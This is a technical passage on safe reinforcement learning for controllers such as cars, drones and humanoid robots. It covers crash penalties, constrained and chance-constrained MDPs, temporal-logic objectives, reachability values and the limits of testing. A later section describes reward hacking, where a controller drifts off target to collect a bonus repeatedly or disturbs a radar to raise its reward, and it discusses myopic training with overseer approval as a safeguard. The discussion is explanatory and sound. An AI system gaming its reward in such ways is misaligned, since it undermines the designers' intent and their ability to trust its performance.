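Requiring a limit $T$ on the time to failure excludes some systems. Take the one-variable system $x_{t+1}=2x_t+u_t$ again, and now suppose that the input can't exceed 1 in size and the machine fails when its deviation reaches 10. The kernel consists of the deviations between $-1$ and 1. From 1.001 the controller can delay failure for 14 steps, and from 1.000001 for 24 steps. Starting outside the kernel but closer to 1 makes the possible delay arbitrarily long, so there is no finite $T$. The satellite avoids this problem because the simulation has finitely many states.

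In continuous time, the assumption contradicts the smooth models that engineers normally use. Massiani and colleagues reply that such models are unrealistic near the edge of the kernel. A standard model of walking predicts falls that take infinitely many steps, but real walkers fall quickly or recover within about two. Massiani and colleagues leave open the question of which conditions would work for a smooth model.

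Penalties are harder to use when the system is noisy. If a strong enough gust can knock a drone out of the air from any state, no controller avoids failure with certainty and the viability kernel is empty. Every controller then risks the penalty, so the penalty's size affects which controller is best, however large it already is. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm performance in this case and suggest a limit on risk instead. When noise still leaves a safe option and the problem is finite, some finite penalty is enough to ensure safety, because there are only finitely many controllers to compare. *ROSARL* (2023) links the size of that penalty to how strongly actions influence the outcome and to the size of the problem.

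SAC creates a similar difficulty even in a deterministic system, because it rewards randomness in the controller's actions. An action whose value is $\Delta$ below the best action's is $e^{-\Delta/\alpha}$ times as likely to be chosen, where $\alpha$ is the weight on randomness. If a penalty puts the value of a fatal action $10\alpha$ below the best action's, a controller that faces this choice 50 times a second still takes the fatal action about once every seven minutes. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty exactly solves the safety-constrained problem here. But when the penalty is above a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state is the same as in the constrained solution. An engineer can therefore train the controller with randomness and then have it always take the most likely action.

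In their experiments, the bonus for randomness also made controllers more robust to noise. Few actions are safe near the edge of a simulated cliff, so a controller rewarded for randomness stays away from it. Controllers trained with a larger α took longer routes to the target but tolerated more noise in their actions than they had encountered in training. The evidence for this robustness is experimental, whereas the result about penalties is a theorem.

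The theorem in *Safe Value Functions* does not cover neural networks either. Its proof treats the values inside and outside the kernel as independent, so a penalty can lower the values outside without changing those inside. In a network, all states share parameters, and the value estimates don't satisfy the Bellman equation exactly. The network may also be unable to represent any safe controller. Massiani and colleagues call it an open question whether a finite penalty is enough for neural network controllers.

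### Limiting expected cost

Instead of putting a price on failure, a designer can set a limit. A *constrained Markov decision process* has a separate cost signal $c(s,a)$ in addition to the reward. (Here cost doesn't mean minus the reward.) The task is to

$$\text{maximise } J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

The cost might be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, or measure the strain on a joint. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the constrained MDP as a common framework for safe reinforcement learning. When the model is known and small, linear programming solves the problem exactly. The unknowns are the discounted frequencies with which the machine takes each action in each state, and both $J$ and $J_c$ are linear in them.

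Larger problems usually need a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, which brings back the penalty in another form. The algorithm trains the controller on the reward $r-\lambda c$ and adjusts λ as it goes:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(J_c-d)\big),$$

where α is now a step size. The penalty rises or falls with the measured cost, like RVI-SAC's automatic penalty for falls. The designer no longer has to guess the penalty, but has to choose $d$ instead, which is often easier to justify.

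The limit can change the kind of controller that is best. In the example with the fast and the careful controller, let the cost be 1 for a failure. The fast controller's expected discounted cost at $\gamma=0.99$ is

$$\frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma(1-p)}\approx0.0098.$$

With a limit of $d=0.005$, always driving fast breaks the limit, and always driving carefully earns less reward than the limit allows. The best solution is to choose at random at the start of each run, driving fast in about 51% of runs. *ProSh* (2025) gives a small example of the same effect, in which the best controller takes each of two actions half the time.

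No fixed penalty makes this mixture the only best choice. With a penalty below about 920 the fast controller is best, and above that the careful one is. At the threshold, both controllers and all mixtures of them have the same score, including mixtures that break the limit. This is why Massiani and colleagues consider penalties suitable for a requirement of zero risk but not for a positive limit. An algorithm that keeps adjusting λ can also end up switching between the two controllers.

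### Expected cost is not a failure probability

The fast controller fails with probability 1, but its expected discounted cost of 0.0098 still satisfies a limit of 0.01. The discount gives late failures almost no weight, so the cost mostly reflects the chance of failing within the first few hundred steps, not the chance of ever failing.

A separate, larger discount factor for the cost reduces this error. With $\gamma=0.9999$ for the cost, the fast controller's expected cost rises from 0.0098 to 0.5. *ProSh* notes that practitioners often choose a higher factor for the cost than for the reward. However, with two discount factors there may be no optimal controller that depends only on the current state.

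Averaging is a problem even without a discount. *SteinGate* (2026) criticises expected-cost limits because many safe runs can offset a rare disaster, as they did for the car that crashed in one run out of a thousand. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, the expected cost stays below its limit in all training episodes, but notes that the cost of an individual run can still exceed that limit. The probability covers the randomness of learning, so it doesn't measure the chance that a particular run goes wrong.

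A sum also doesn't limit the worst moment of a run. If the cost is a robot's tilt in degrees, one step at 40 degrees adds as much to the undiscounted sum as 40 steps at 1 degree. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore constrains the largest cost along the run.

### From a cost limit to a probability

A limit on expected cost can imply a limit on the probability of failure. Suppose a run has $n$ steps, and the cost is 1 at every step in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the total cost is the number of unsafe steps, which is at least 1 in every run that fails. The expected cost is therefore at least the probability of failure, so keeping the expected cost below δ keeps the probability below δ.

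Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend this argument to discounted costs. They subtract $\delta/n$ from the cost at every step, so an unsafe step costs $1-\delta/n$ and a safe one earns a credit of $\delta/n$. The constraint is that the expected discounted total must not exceed zero. At $\gamma=1$, this guarantees a failure probability of at most δ over the run. For smaller γ, the guarantee weakens to

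$$\Pr(\text{failure})\le\delta\,\kappa,\qquad \kappa=\frac1n\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{-k}.$$

The factor κ appears because discounting reduces the weight of a late failure but barely reduces the credit from early safe steps. For a fixed run length, κ approaches 1 as γ approaches 1. In a 10-second run with 50 decisions per second, κ is about 1.03 at $\gamma=0.9999$, 1.3 at $\gamma=0.999$ and 30 at $\gamma=0.99$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a design limit of 1% therefore guarantees only that at most 30% of runs fail. The designer can restore the 1% guarantee by dividing the credit by κ, which makes the constraint stricter.

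Even at $\gamma=1$, a limit on expected cost is not equivalent to a limit on the probability of failure. A controller that fails in 1% of runs and then spends 100 steps in unsafe states averages one unsafe step per run. It meets a probability limit of 1% but exceeds the corresponding cost limit of 0.01 by a factor of 100. Any controller that meets the cost limit also meets the probability limit, but the cost limit may exclude good controllers.

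Mestres and colleagues combined this constraint with PPO. Each update follows the reward gradient as closely as it can while keeping the estimated cost within its limit, or reducing the cost if it is over the limit. They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl in simulation, with limits such as a minimum hip height, and compared the results over five random seeds. Their method violated the limits much less often than ordinary PPO. In the squatting task, it was also safer than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and earned a similar reward. The trained controllers ran on the real robot without further training.

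Ordinary PPO with a penalty did about as well in the squatting task when the penalty had the right weight. That weight varied a lot between tasks, and Mestres and colleagues know of no clear way to choose it in advance. For a small Crazyflie drone that had to dodge moving obstacles, PPO with penalties still gave up safety for reward, and larger penalties made training unstable. So even where the theory allows a very large penalty, the advice to choose one has a practical limit. The new method kept the violation rate low and avoided the obstacles on the real drone.

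The theorems bound how far the controller can exceed the limit during training, but they do not certify these robots. The bound includes the bias of PPO's estimates, which nobody can calculate tightly, and the theorems require an enormous number of runs. To estimate the constraint and its gradient to within 0.01, with a 0.1% chance of error per update, a network with 100,000 parameters would need about 40 billion runs for each update, even if no component of the gradient samples exceeded 1 in size. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't meet this requirement. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, make the more general point that constrained training gives no formal guarantee for the learned controller. To obtain one, they allow only actions after which a learned backup controller can still bring the machine safely into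 a small certified region.

### Constraining the probability directly

A *chance-constrained* Markov decision process limits the probability of a costly run instead of the average cost:

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\le d\Big)\ge1-\delta.$$

This is harder to handle, because the probability for a whole run is not a sum of separate contributions from each step. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, recover a step-by-step calculation by keeping track of the remaining budget $b$. It starts at $d$ and shrinks by each discounted cost. If $q(s,b,t)$ is the probability of running out of budget from state $s$ at step $t$, then

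$$q(s,b,t)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,q(s',b',t+1),$$

where $b'$ is the budget after the current step. At the end of the calculation, $q$ is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. The controller has to see the budget as well as the state, since a machine that has used most of its budget may need to act more cautiously than one that hasn't.

The calculation stops once the remaining discounted costs are negligible. At $\gamma=0.99$, with costs of at most 1 per step, 922 steps are enough to keep the ignored costs to a total of at most 0.01. Every cost is rounded up and the initial budget is rounded down, so rounding can't make an over-budget controller appear to be within budget. When the transition probabilities are unknown, the method estimates them from samples and uses the most pessimistic probabilities consistent with the data. With high probability, the resulting bound holds for every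 candidate controller at once, so the same samples can be used for all of them.

Lu and Yi show that the number of samples, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, is

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|}{1-\gamma}\left[\Big(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{1}{\rho}\Big)^2\right],$$

where ε is the acceptable loss in return and ρ is the safety margin of the controller that serves as the benchmark. Halving the margin multiplies the second term by four. No method can do substantially better in general.

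The method was tested on a simulated power grid with a battery, where the discounted severity of line overloads was allowed to exceed 0.3 in at most 15% of runs. A limit on expected cost can enforce this requirement. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative cost exceeds $d$ is at most its mean divided by $d$, so it is enough to keep the mean discounted severity at or below $0.15\times0.3=0.045$.

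| Method | Samples per state and action | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint | 5000 | 4.464 in all 60 trials |
| Expected-cost limit | up to 10,000 | no controller |
| Expected-cost limit | 20,000 | 4.453 on average |
| Expected-cost limit | 1,000,000 | 4.455 on average |

The final returns differ by only about 0.2%, so the main practical advantage in this test is needing less data. The guarantee covers finite problems in which each action has a limited number of possible next states. It also assumes that a planner can solve the constrained problem, which may take too long. For controllers with continuous parameters, Lu and Yi offer a policy gradient method that tests each candidate on fresh runs and may end without accepting any.

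The cost inside the probability is still discounted, so at $\gamma=0.99$ and $d=0.3$, a single failure with a cost of 1 exceeds the budget only if it happens within the first 119 steps. The fast controller is certain to fail eventually, but it exceeds the budget in only about 1.2% of runs. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead computes a lower bound on the probability that the machine reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state, and uses that bound as the constraint during training.

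## Requirements that a discounted sum does not capture

A larger crash penalty or a stricter cost limit helps only if a sum of rewards can express the requirement. For some requirements, no reward function works. In other cases, a suitable reward function exists, but the designer writes a different one and the learning algorithm optimises that.

### A task with no suitable reward

Take the packing machine that alternates between loading and unloading, but give it a controller that can tell the two phases apart. Suppose the motor overheats if it runs fast in both phases, and the glue sets too early if it runs slowly in both. The requirement is to run fast in exactly one phase, and it doesn't matter which. Let $L_f$ and $L_s$ be the rewards for fast and slow loading, and $U_f$ and $U_s$ those for unloading. Apart from a common factor of $1/(1-\gamma^2)$, the returns from a start in the loading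 phase are:

| Loading | Unloading | Return | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Slow | $L_f+\gamma U_s$ | Yes |
| Slow | Fast | $L_s+\gamma U_f$ | Yes |
| Fast | Fast | $L_f+\gamma U_f$ | No |
| Slow | Slow | $L_s+\gamma U_s$ | No |

For any rewards and any γ, the returns of the two acceptable controllers add up to the same total as the returns of the two unacceptable ones. So the acceptable controllers can't both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones.

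*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses a two-state task to prove that some tasks cannot be expressed by a *Markov reward*, which is a reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Another example is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction but may choose any of the four. A third example is less worrying because it involves two controllers that differ only in a state the machine never reaches, so they always have the same return.

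If a controller can run slow or fast in each of two states, and only running fast in both is unacceptable, a small penalty for running fast gives the unacceptable controller the lowest score of the four. But the penalty also gives the controller that always runs slow the highest score. If the designer wants the three acceptable controllers to score exactly the same, no reward will work, because any reward that makes those three equal gives the unacceptable one the same score too.

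For a finite problem with known transition probabilities, Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. A controller's return is linear in the rewards, so each requirement that one controller outperform another is a linear inequality, and linear programming can solve them together in polynomial time. They ran the algorithm on 200 random tasks per setting, mostly in problems with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no suitable reward. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without having one that works in both, so a reward that is suitable in a simulator may not be suitable on the real machine.

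The packing machine needs only one bit of memory. If the state during unloading includes the speed of the last loading phase, the designer can give a reward of 1 when the unloading speed differs from it and 0 when they match. Bowling and colleagues point out that the negative results concern rewards defined on the environment's original states, so adding memory doesn't contradict them. The memory has to stay small, though. Abel and colleagues avoid rewards that depend on the whole history because the number of possible histories grows so fast with length that learning becomes impractical.

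*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that these counterexamples do not fully describe which tasks are expressible. It studies three further classes of task that a discounted sum may not capture. These are tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and *modal* tasks, which concern what the machine could do as well as what it does. An example of a modal requirement is "Always be able to return to the charger."

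### Always avoid A, and visit B again and again

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a formal language for requirements on whole runs. Suppose a delivery robot must never enter a stairwell, A, and must keep coming back to its depot, B. In LTL this is

$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg A\;\wedge\;\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,B,$$

where $\mathsf G$ means "always", $\mathsf F$ means "eventually", $\neg$ means "not" and $\wedge$ means "and". The part $\mathsf{GF}\,B$ requires that, at every moment, another visit to B still lies ahead. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, translate some standard control tasks in the same way. Balancing a pole is $\mathsf G\,\textit{up}$, and swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there is $\mathsf{FG}\,\textit{up}$, "eventually always up".

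Each run either satisfies the formula or violates it, so the natural objective is the probability of satisfying it. A reward of 1 for each visit to B instead measures how often the robot visits B. Suppose a careful robot visits the depot every ten steps and never enters the stairwell. A reckless one falls down the stairs immediately in half of all runs and is at the depot at every step in the other half. The careful robot satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the reckless one with probability 0.5. But the reckless robot has the higher average reward, 0.5 compared with 0.1, and at $\gamma=0.99$ it has the higher return, about 50 compared with 10.5.

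*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives a four-state example with the same flaw. One action satisfies the formula with certainty, and another is a gamble that allows more frequent visits if it succeeds. When the gamble has a success probability above one half, it has the higher average reward and, for γ close enough to 1, the higher discounted return. A longer horizon therefore doesn't help. A large enough penalty for entering the stairwell would help, but its size again depends on the probabilities.

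### From a formula to rewards

The remedy begins with an *automaton*, a small device that reads the run step by step and records what matters for the formula. The robot's formula needs two states, "safe" and "trap". Entering A moves the automaton from "safe" to "trap", where it stays forever. A visit to B while the automaton is in "safe" counts as an accepting step. The run satisfies the formula exactly when it contains infinitely many accepting steps. Automata of this kind can represent all *ω-regular* requirements, which include everything LTL can express.

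The learning algorithm then works on pairs of a machine state and a memory state. The set of these pairs, called the product, can be much larger than the set of machine states. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a task in which a robot repeatedly checks on a baby, returns to its charger, avoids a danger zone and fetches an adult if the baby wakes up. The automaton that provides the memory has 47 states, and the product has 940.

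Some formulas also require the controller to guess. For "eventually stay in room 1 forever, or eventually stay in room 2 forever", no finite part of the run shows that the robot will never leave the room again. The controller therefore gets extra actions to announce that it has settled in a room. If the robot leaves afterwards, that run can't produce any more accepting steps.

Hahn and colleagues turn accepting steps into rewards by adding an artificial end state. After each accepting step the run moves to this state with probability $1-\zeta$, where ζ is slightly below 1, and the only reward is for getting there. A robot that keeps visiting B gets there eventually with certainty, whether it visits at every step or at every tenth. A robot that makes $k$ visits and then falls down the stairs gets there with probability

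$$1-\zeta^k\;\le\;k(1-\zeta).$$

For $k=20$, this is 88% at $\zeta=0.9$ but only 0.2% at $\zeta=0.9999$. Hahn and colleagues prove that, above some threshold for ζ, every controller with the highest chance of reaching the end state also has the highest chance of satisfying the formula. It is enough that

$$(1-\zeta)\,f_{\max}<\delta,$$

where $f_{\max}$ is the largest expected number of accepting steps before a run settles into its final pattern, and δ is the difference in satisfaction probability between the best controller and the next best. Both numbers depend on transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know. If some controller satisfies the formula with certainty, any ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory. In practice it still has to be high. On a 41-state test problem, Q-learning couldn't tell a controller that always succeeds from one that always fails until ζ was close to 1.

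This translation has no discount factor, which can cause Q-learning to fail. Bozkurt and colleagues note that if every value estimate starts at 1, Q-learning may never lower any of them. They use two discount factors instead. An accepting state gives a reward of $1-\gamma_B$ and discounts future rewards by $\gamma_B$. Every other state gives no reward and discounts by $\gamma$, which must be much closer to 1 than $\gamma_B$ is. If $\gamma$ were exactly 1, a run with $k$ visits to accepting states would have a return of $1-\gamma_B^k$, which tends to 1 as $k$ grows. Pitis's axioms allow this kind of state-dependent discount.

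With γ below 1, the time between visits matters. If the robot starts at B and returns every $m$ steps, its value is

$$\frac{1-\gamma_B}{1-\gamma_B\,\gamma^{m-1}}.$$

Bozkurt and colleagues used $\gamma_B=0.99$ and $\gamma=0.99999$ in their experiments. With these settings, the careful robot that returns every ten steps has a value of 0.99, compared with 0.5 for the reckless robot. If the building were so large that the careful robot could return only every 2000 steps, its value would fall to 0.34, below the reckless robot's. Raising γ to 0.999999 would rank the careful robot higher again. For any given finite problem, some γ below 1 is high enough, but how high it must be depends on how long the machine takes between visits and how close the controllers' satisfaction probabilities are. Yang and colleagues point out that these depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

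In their simplest experiment, Bozkurt and colleagues trained a robot on a grid of 20 cells to reach a safe resting place. On the shortest route, it would have slipped into a forbidden cell with probability 0.2. After 100,000 training runs, it took a detour that almost certainly avoids the forbidden cells. Hahn and colleagues tested their version on 21 problems, and a separate program with full knowledge of the probabilities confirmed the results. The largest problem had 122 states before the automaton was added, so these tests provide little evidence about how the method would perform on a humanoid robot. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* that rewards arrive very late in the 2018 method, so training needs long runs. Their revised method gives rewards earlier and is equivalent to a discounted objective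 with a modified discount.

### No finite sample is enough

Yang and colleagues prove that no amount of data fixed in advance is enough to find out how high γ has to be for every problem. Suppose a machine has two buttons. Each press of the first leads to the goal with probability $p$, and each press of the second leads to a dead end with probability $p$. Otherwise nothing happens. The requirement is to reach the goal eventually. Always pressing the first button succeeds with probability 1, and always pressing the second succeeds with probability 0.

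Until something happens, the learner has no evidence about which button is which. The chance that nothing happens in $N$ presses is $(1-p)^N$, and in that case the learner can only guess. To find a nearly optimal controller with probability at least $1-\delta$, it therefore needs at least

$$N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

presses. For 90% confidence, this is about 1600 when $p$ is one in a thousand and 1.6 million when it is one in a million. The learner doesn't know $p$, so it can never be sure that it has pressed often enough.

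Discounting avoids this difficulty by making the choice of button unimportant. With a reward of 1 per step at the goal, $\gamma=0.99$ and $p$ at one in a million, always pressing the right button has a return of about 0.0099, out of a possible 100. A learner allowed an error of 0.01 can therefore pick either button. Discounted returns are easier to learn partly because rare or distant events have little effect on them.

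The full theorem is that a guarantee of this kind is possible if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the run satisfies the formula. "The car never collides" doesn't meet this condition, but "the car doesn't collide in the next 3600 steps" does. With the time limit, a danger of one in a million per step changes the probability of success by at most 0.36 percentage points, so a learner with a larger tolerance can miss the danger and still meet the guarantee. The theorem holds even if the learner can query a simulator in any state.

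Yang and colleagues ran several published algorithms on the two-button problem and on a second task. The number of samples needed rose steeply as $p$ fell, as the theorem predicts. They also note that the engineer can weaken the requirement by setting a time limit, accepting whatever error bound the data support (which may be useless), or relaxing the formula. A guarantee becomes possible if the engineer knows the smallest non-zero transition probability, but that number is hard to obtain for a machine with rare faults.

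### Average reward with memory

No fixed recipe can turn every LTL formula into discounted rewards without knowing the transition probabilities. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) show that average reward does no better if the rewards have no memory. Their example is a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. After the visit it stays on the road forever, so its average reward is the reward for a step on the road. A car that never visits the station has the same average reward, whatever the rewards are.

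A *reward machine* solves this by adding a counter with three values: no visits, one visit, and more than one. The designer gives a reward of 1 for each step on the road while the counter is at one, and 0 otherwise. Cars that visit exactly once then have an average reward of 1, and all others have 0. The timing of the visit doesn't matter, because a finite delay doesn't change the average reward.

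Le and colleagues prove that a reward machine of this kind exists for every ω-regular requirement on a finite problem, and that the designer can build it without knowing the transition probabilities. The machine gives the full average reward only to a run that eventually settles into one of a list of patterns. Each pattern fixes one action per state and is certain to keep producing accepting steps. This restriction is needed because, if the delivery robot received 1 at every step from which it could still return to the depot, it could get the maximum reward without ever going back.

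The theorem shifts the difficulty to learning. Le and colleagues' algorithm approximately solves a sequence of discounted problems, and its controllers become optimal in the limit. Because of the two-button problem, the engineer can't determine from the algorithm when to stop. The sample bound for average reward by Jiao and colleagues doesn't contradict this, since it depends on the spread of the differential values, which is also unknown during learning. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) continues this work for tasks with no natural end.

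### The worst moment of a run

For a collision, neither the total nor the average matters, only the smallest gap during the run. Let $g(s)$ be a safety margin that is positive in safe states and zero or negative in the failure set. For the car, $g$ can simply be the gap. The safety value of a state is the best worst margin that any controller can achieve from it:

$$V(s)=\max_\pi\,\min_{t\ge0}\,g(s_t).$$

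States with a positive value lie in the viability kernel. This formula comes from *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, a branch of control theory that treats the disturbance, here an unpredictable leading car, as an opponent. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the value as the worst margin, which the controller maximises and the disturbance minimises. This matches the car's specification.

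Without an opponent or randomness, the value satisfies a Bellman equation with a minimum where the sum used to be:

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{g(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big\}.$$

This equation has many solutions, so its operator isn't a contraction. For example, if no margin is below $-10$, setting $V=-10$ in every state satisfies the equation, because the minimum of $g(s)$ and $-10$ is $-10$. A learning algorithm that starts with these values never changes them.

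Fisac and colleagues added a discount factor in 2019 to solve this problem. With the sign convention used here, the equation that *λ-Reachability* (2026) gives for their method becomes

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,g(s)+\gamma\,\min\Big\{g(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big\}.$$

This operator is a contraction, so the solution is unique and methods such as Q-learning can search for it. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true safety value. *λ-Reachability*, which applies such equations to humanoid robots, interprets γ as the probability that the run continues.

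For any fixed γ, however, the solution can call a doomed state safe. Suppose a car's brakes have failed and the gap shrinks by one metre per decision until the car hits the one in front, after which the margin is $-1$ forever. The true safety value is $-1$ from every starting gap. The discounted values are:

| Starting gap | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma=0.99$ | $\gamma=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | −0.10 | −0.90 | −0.99 |
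| 5 m | 0.78 | −0.79 | −0.98 |
| 10 m | 3.8 | −0.36 | −0.93 |
| 20 m | 12.0 | 1.2 | −0.77 |

At $\gamma=0.99$, a crash that is certain to happen in 20 steps gets a positive value, because the large margins before it still count toward the value. A discounted sum is short-sighted in the same way, but gives the worst moment much less weight.

*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises earlier discounted formulations that obtain a contraction by changing what the value means. It proposes an operator intended to preserve the boundary between positive and negative values, and its numerical results agree closely with those of standard Hamilton–Jacobi solvers. Those solvers are rigorous but impractical for systems with many state variables, which is the reason for using reinforcement learning. Using a neural network reintroduces approximation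 error, so if its values are within ε of the true ones, only states with an estimate above ε are certain to be safe.

### Rewards that express something else

Even when a suitable reward exists, the designer may not find it. Suppose a driving reward gives 1 per second on the move and $-100$ for a crash, after which the car drives on. Ignoring discounting, a car that crashes once every 100 seconds, or every three kilometres at 30 metres per second, scores the same as a parked car, and one that crashes less often scores higher. To lower the break-even rate to one crash per million kilometres, the designer would have to raise the penalty to about 33 million.

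A designer can check a reward without any training or a simulator by comparing two outcomes and seeing whether the reward ranks them as the designer would. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox and colleagues audited the rewards in published work on autonomous driving and asked the researchers who did that work about the details.

Part of the difficulty is that rewards serve two purposes. Abel and colleagues distinguish the reward that defines a task from the "bread crumbs" that help the machine learn it. Suppose the designer of the car-following controller adds a bonus of 10 whenever the gap comes back to within a metre of the target. A car can collect this bonus repeatedly by drifting out and returning, but never by staying on target. If drifting out immediately reduces the reward by 3 and the return comes five steps later, the detour increases the discounted sum whenever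 $10\gamma^5>3$, or γ is above about 0.79.

There is a safe way to leave bread crumbs. The designer picks a bounded function Φ that is higher in more promising states, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to each reward. Over a run these additions cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0).$$

The total of the added rewards depends only on the starting state, so it shifts every controller's return by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. The car gains some reward when it returns to the target, but it lost as much, after discounting, when it left. The added rewards therefore don't distort the original reward, but they don't correct it if it was wrong.

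Abel and colleagues also designed a reward from the behaviour they wanted. In a small grid world where a robot slips sideways with probability 0.35, they wanted the robot, when next to a fire, to move only in directions from which it couldn't slip into the flames. Their linear program produced a reward for exactly this behaviour, and Q-learning learned it quickly across 50 runs. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and $-1$ for the fire, the learned controllers still differed slightly from the intended ones after training had converged. Designing the reward required a complete list of acceptable controllers and a model of the environment, which the designer of a real robot seldom has.

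### Shorter horizons as a safeguard

The drifting car exploits a flawed reward over several steps by accepting a loss of reward now to collect a bonus later. With γ below 0.79, the discounted bonus would not make up for the loss. A low discount factor can therefore limit *reward hacking*, in which a controller scores well in a way that the designer didn't intend. But it also removes useful foresight, which can be dangerous, as with the car that failed to brake at $\gamma=0.8$.

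In *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", Farquhar and colleagues propose to take the foresight from an overseer instead. The controller maximises

$$r(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

at each step and ignores all later rewards. The second term, the approval, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. An overseer who understands driving would approve of braking early and would not approve of drifting out to collect a bonus. The controller also has no reason to learn a strategy that the overseer can't follow, since it would get neither extra reward nor extra approval for the early steps.

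Shortening the horizon does not prevent all reward hacking. If the reward depends on a radar reading and the controller can disturb the radar, it can still raise its reward within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues consider single-step hacking easier to deal with than multi-step hacking, which seems plausible because the cause and the gain occur in the same step.

The drawback is that the controller plans no better than its overseer. If the overseer doesn't recognize the value of walking 100 steps without reward to reach a place that gives twice as much, the robot from the earlier example stays where it is and collects only about half as much reward over a long run. For the car that must brake now, full braking carries a penalty of 64 per decision. A controller that looks one step ahead brakes only if the overseer's approval for braking exceeds the approval for coasting by more than 64,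 and this has to hold at each of the 125 decisions until the speeds match.

The Bellman equation gives a rough measure of the loss. If $r$ were correct and the approval were exactly γ times the next state's best value under the designer's true preferences, choosing the best action one step at a time would reproduce the best long-horizon controller. Errors in the overseer's estimates of those values can reduce performance as much as errors in any other approximate value function, so a small, consistent misjudgement can add up to a large loss.

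## Testing and verifying a trained controller

The theorems about stability and penalties apply to the best controller for an objective, or to one that is provably close to it. Engineers install whatever network the learning algorithm had reached when training stopped. The bound on control loss from value errors could show that this network is close to the best controller, but calculating it requires the network's largest value error over all states, which nobody knows.

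The gap can be large even in a simple task. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train five controllers to keep a simulated car from hitting a car ahead, which drives at constant speed. The controllers make ten decisions a second. Each decision receives a reward of up to 10, with more for gentler acceleration, and a collision brings a penalty of 2000. The discount factor is 0.99.

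The best controller for this objective avoids every avoidable collision. The simulated car can brake at 100 metres per second squared, more than ten times as hard as a real car, so from any gap up to 100 metres it needs at most about 14 decisions of full braking. This braking loses at most 140 in reward, whereas a collision 14 decisions away has a discounted penalty above 1700. Yet the trained controllers crashed in 12% to 33% of test runs. These crashes were avoidable, because repaired versions of the same controllers completed the same tests without crashing. So the reward and the discount factor were adequate here, and PPO hadn't found the optimum.

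### How much clean test runs can show

Those failures were so common that a few dozen test runs would have revealed them. Testing says less about a controller that passes. Suppose a controller fails with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 0.05 and solve for $p$:

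$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Cook (2010) derives the result in this way in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) call it the Rule of Three in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. After 1000 clean runs, a failure rate of 0.3% is still possible. The controller needs three million clean runs to bring that figure down to one in a million.

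Under guidance for certifying large passenger aircraft, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, which usually means about $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. By the Rule of Three, demonstrating this rate would take three billion test hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand simulators running at 100 times real speed could finish in about three and a half years, but testing would have to start again if the controller were retrained, because the earlier hours would not count as tests of the new network.

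One failure in $n$ runs raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so a team that wants to show a rate below one in a thousand needs about 4700 runs instead of 3000.

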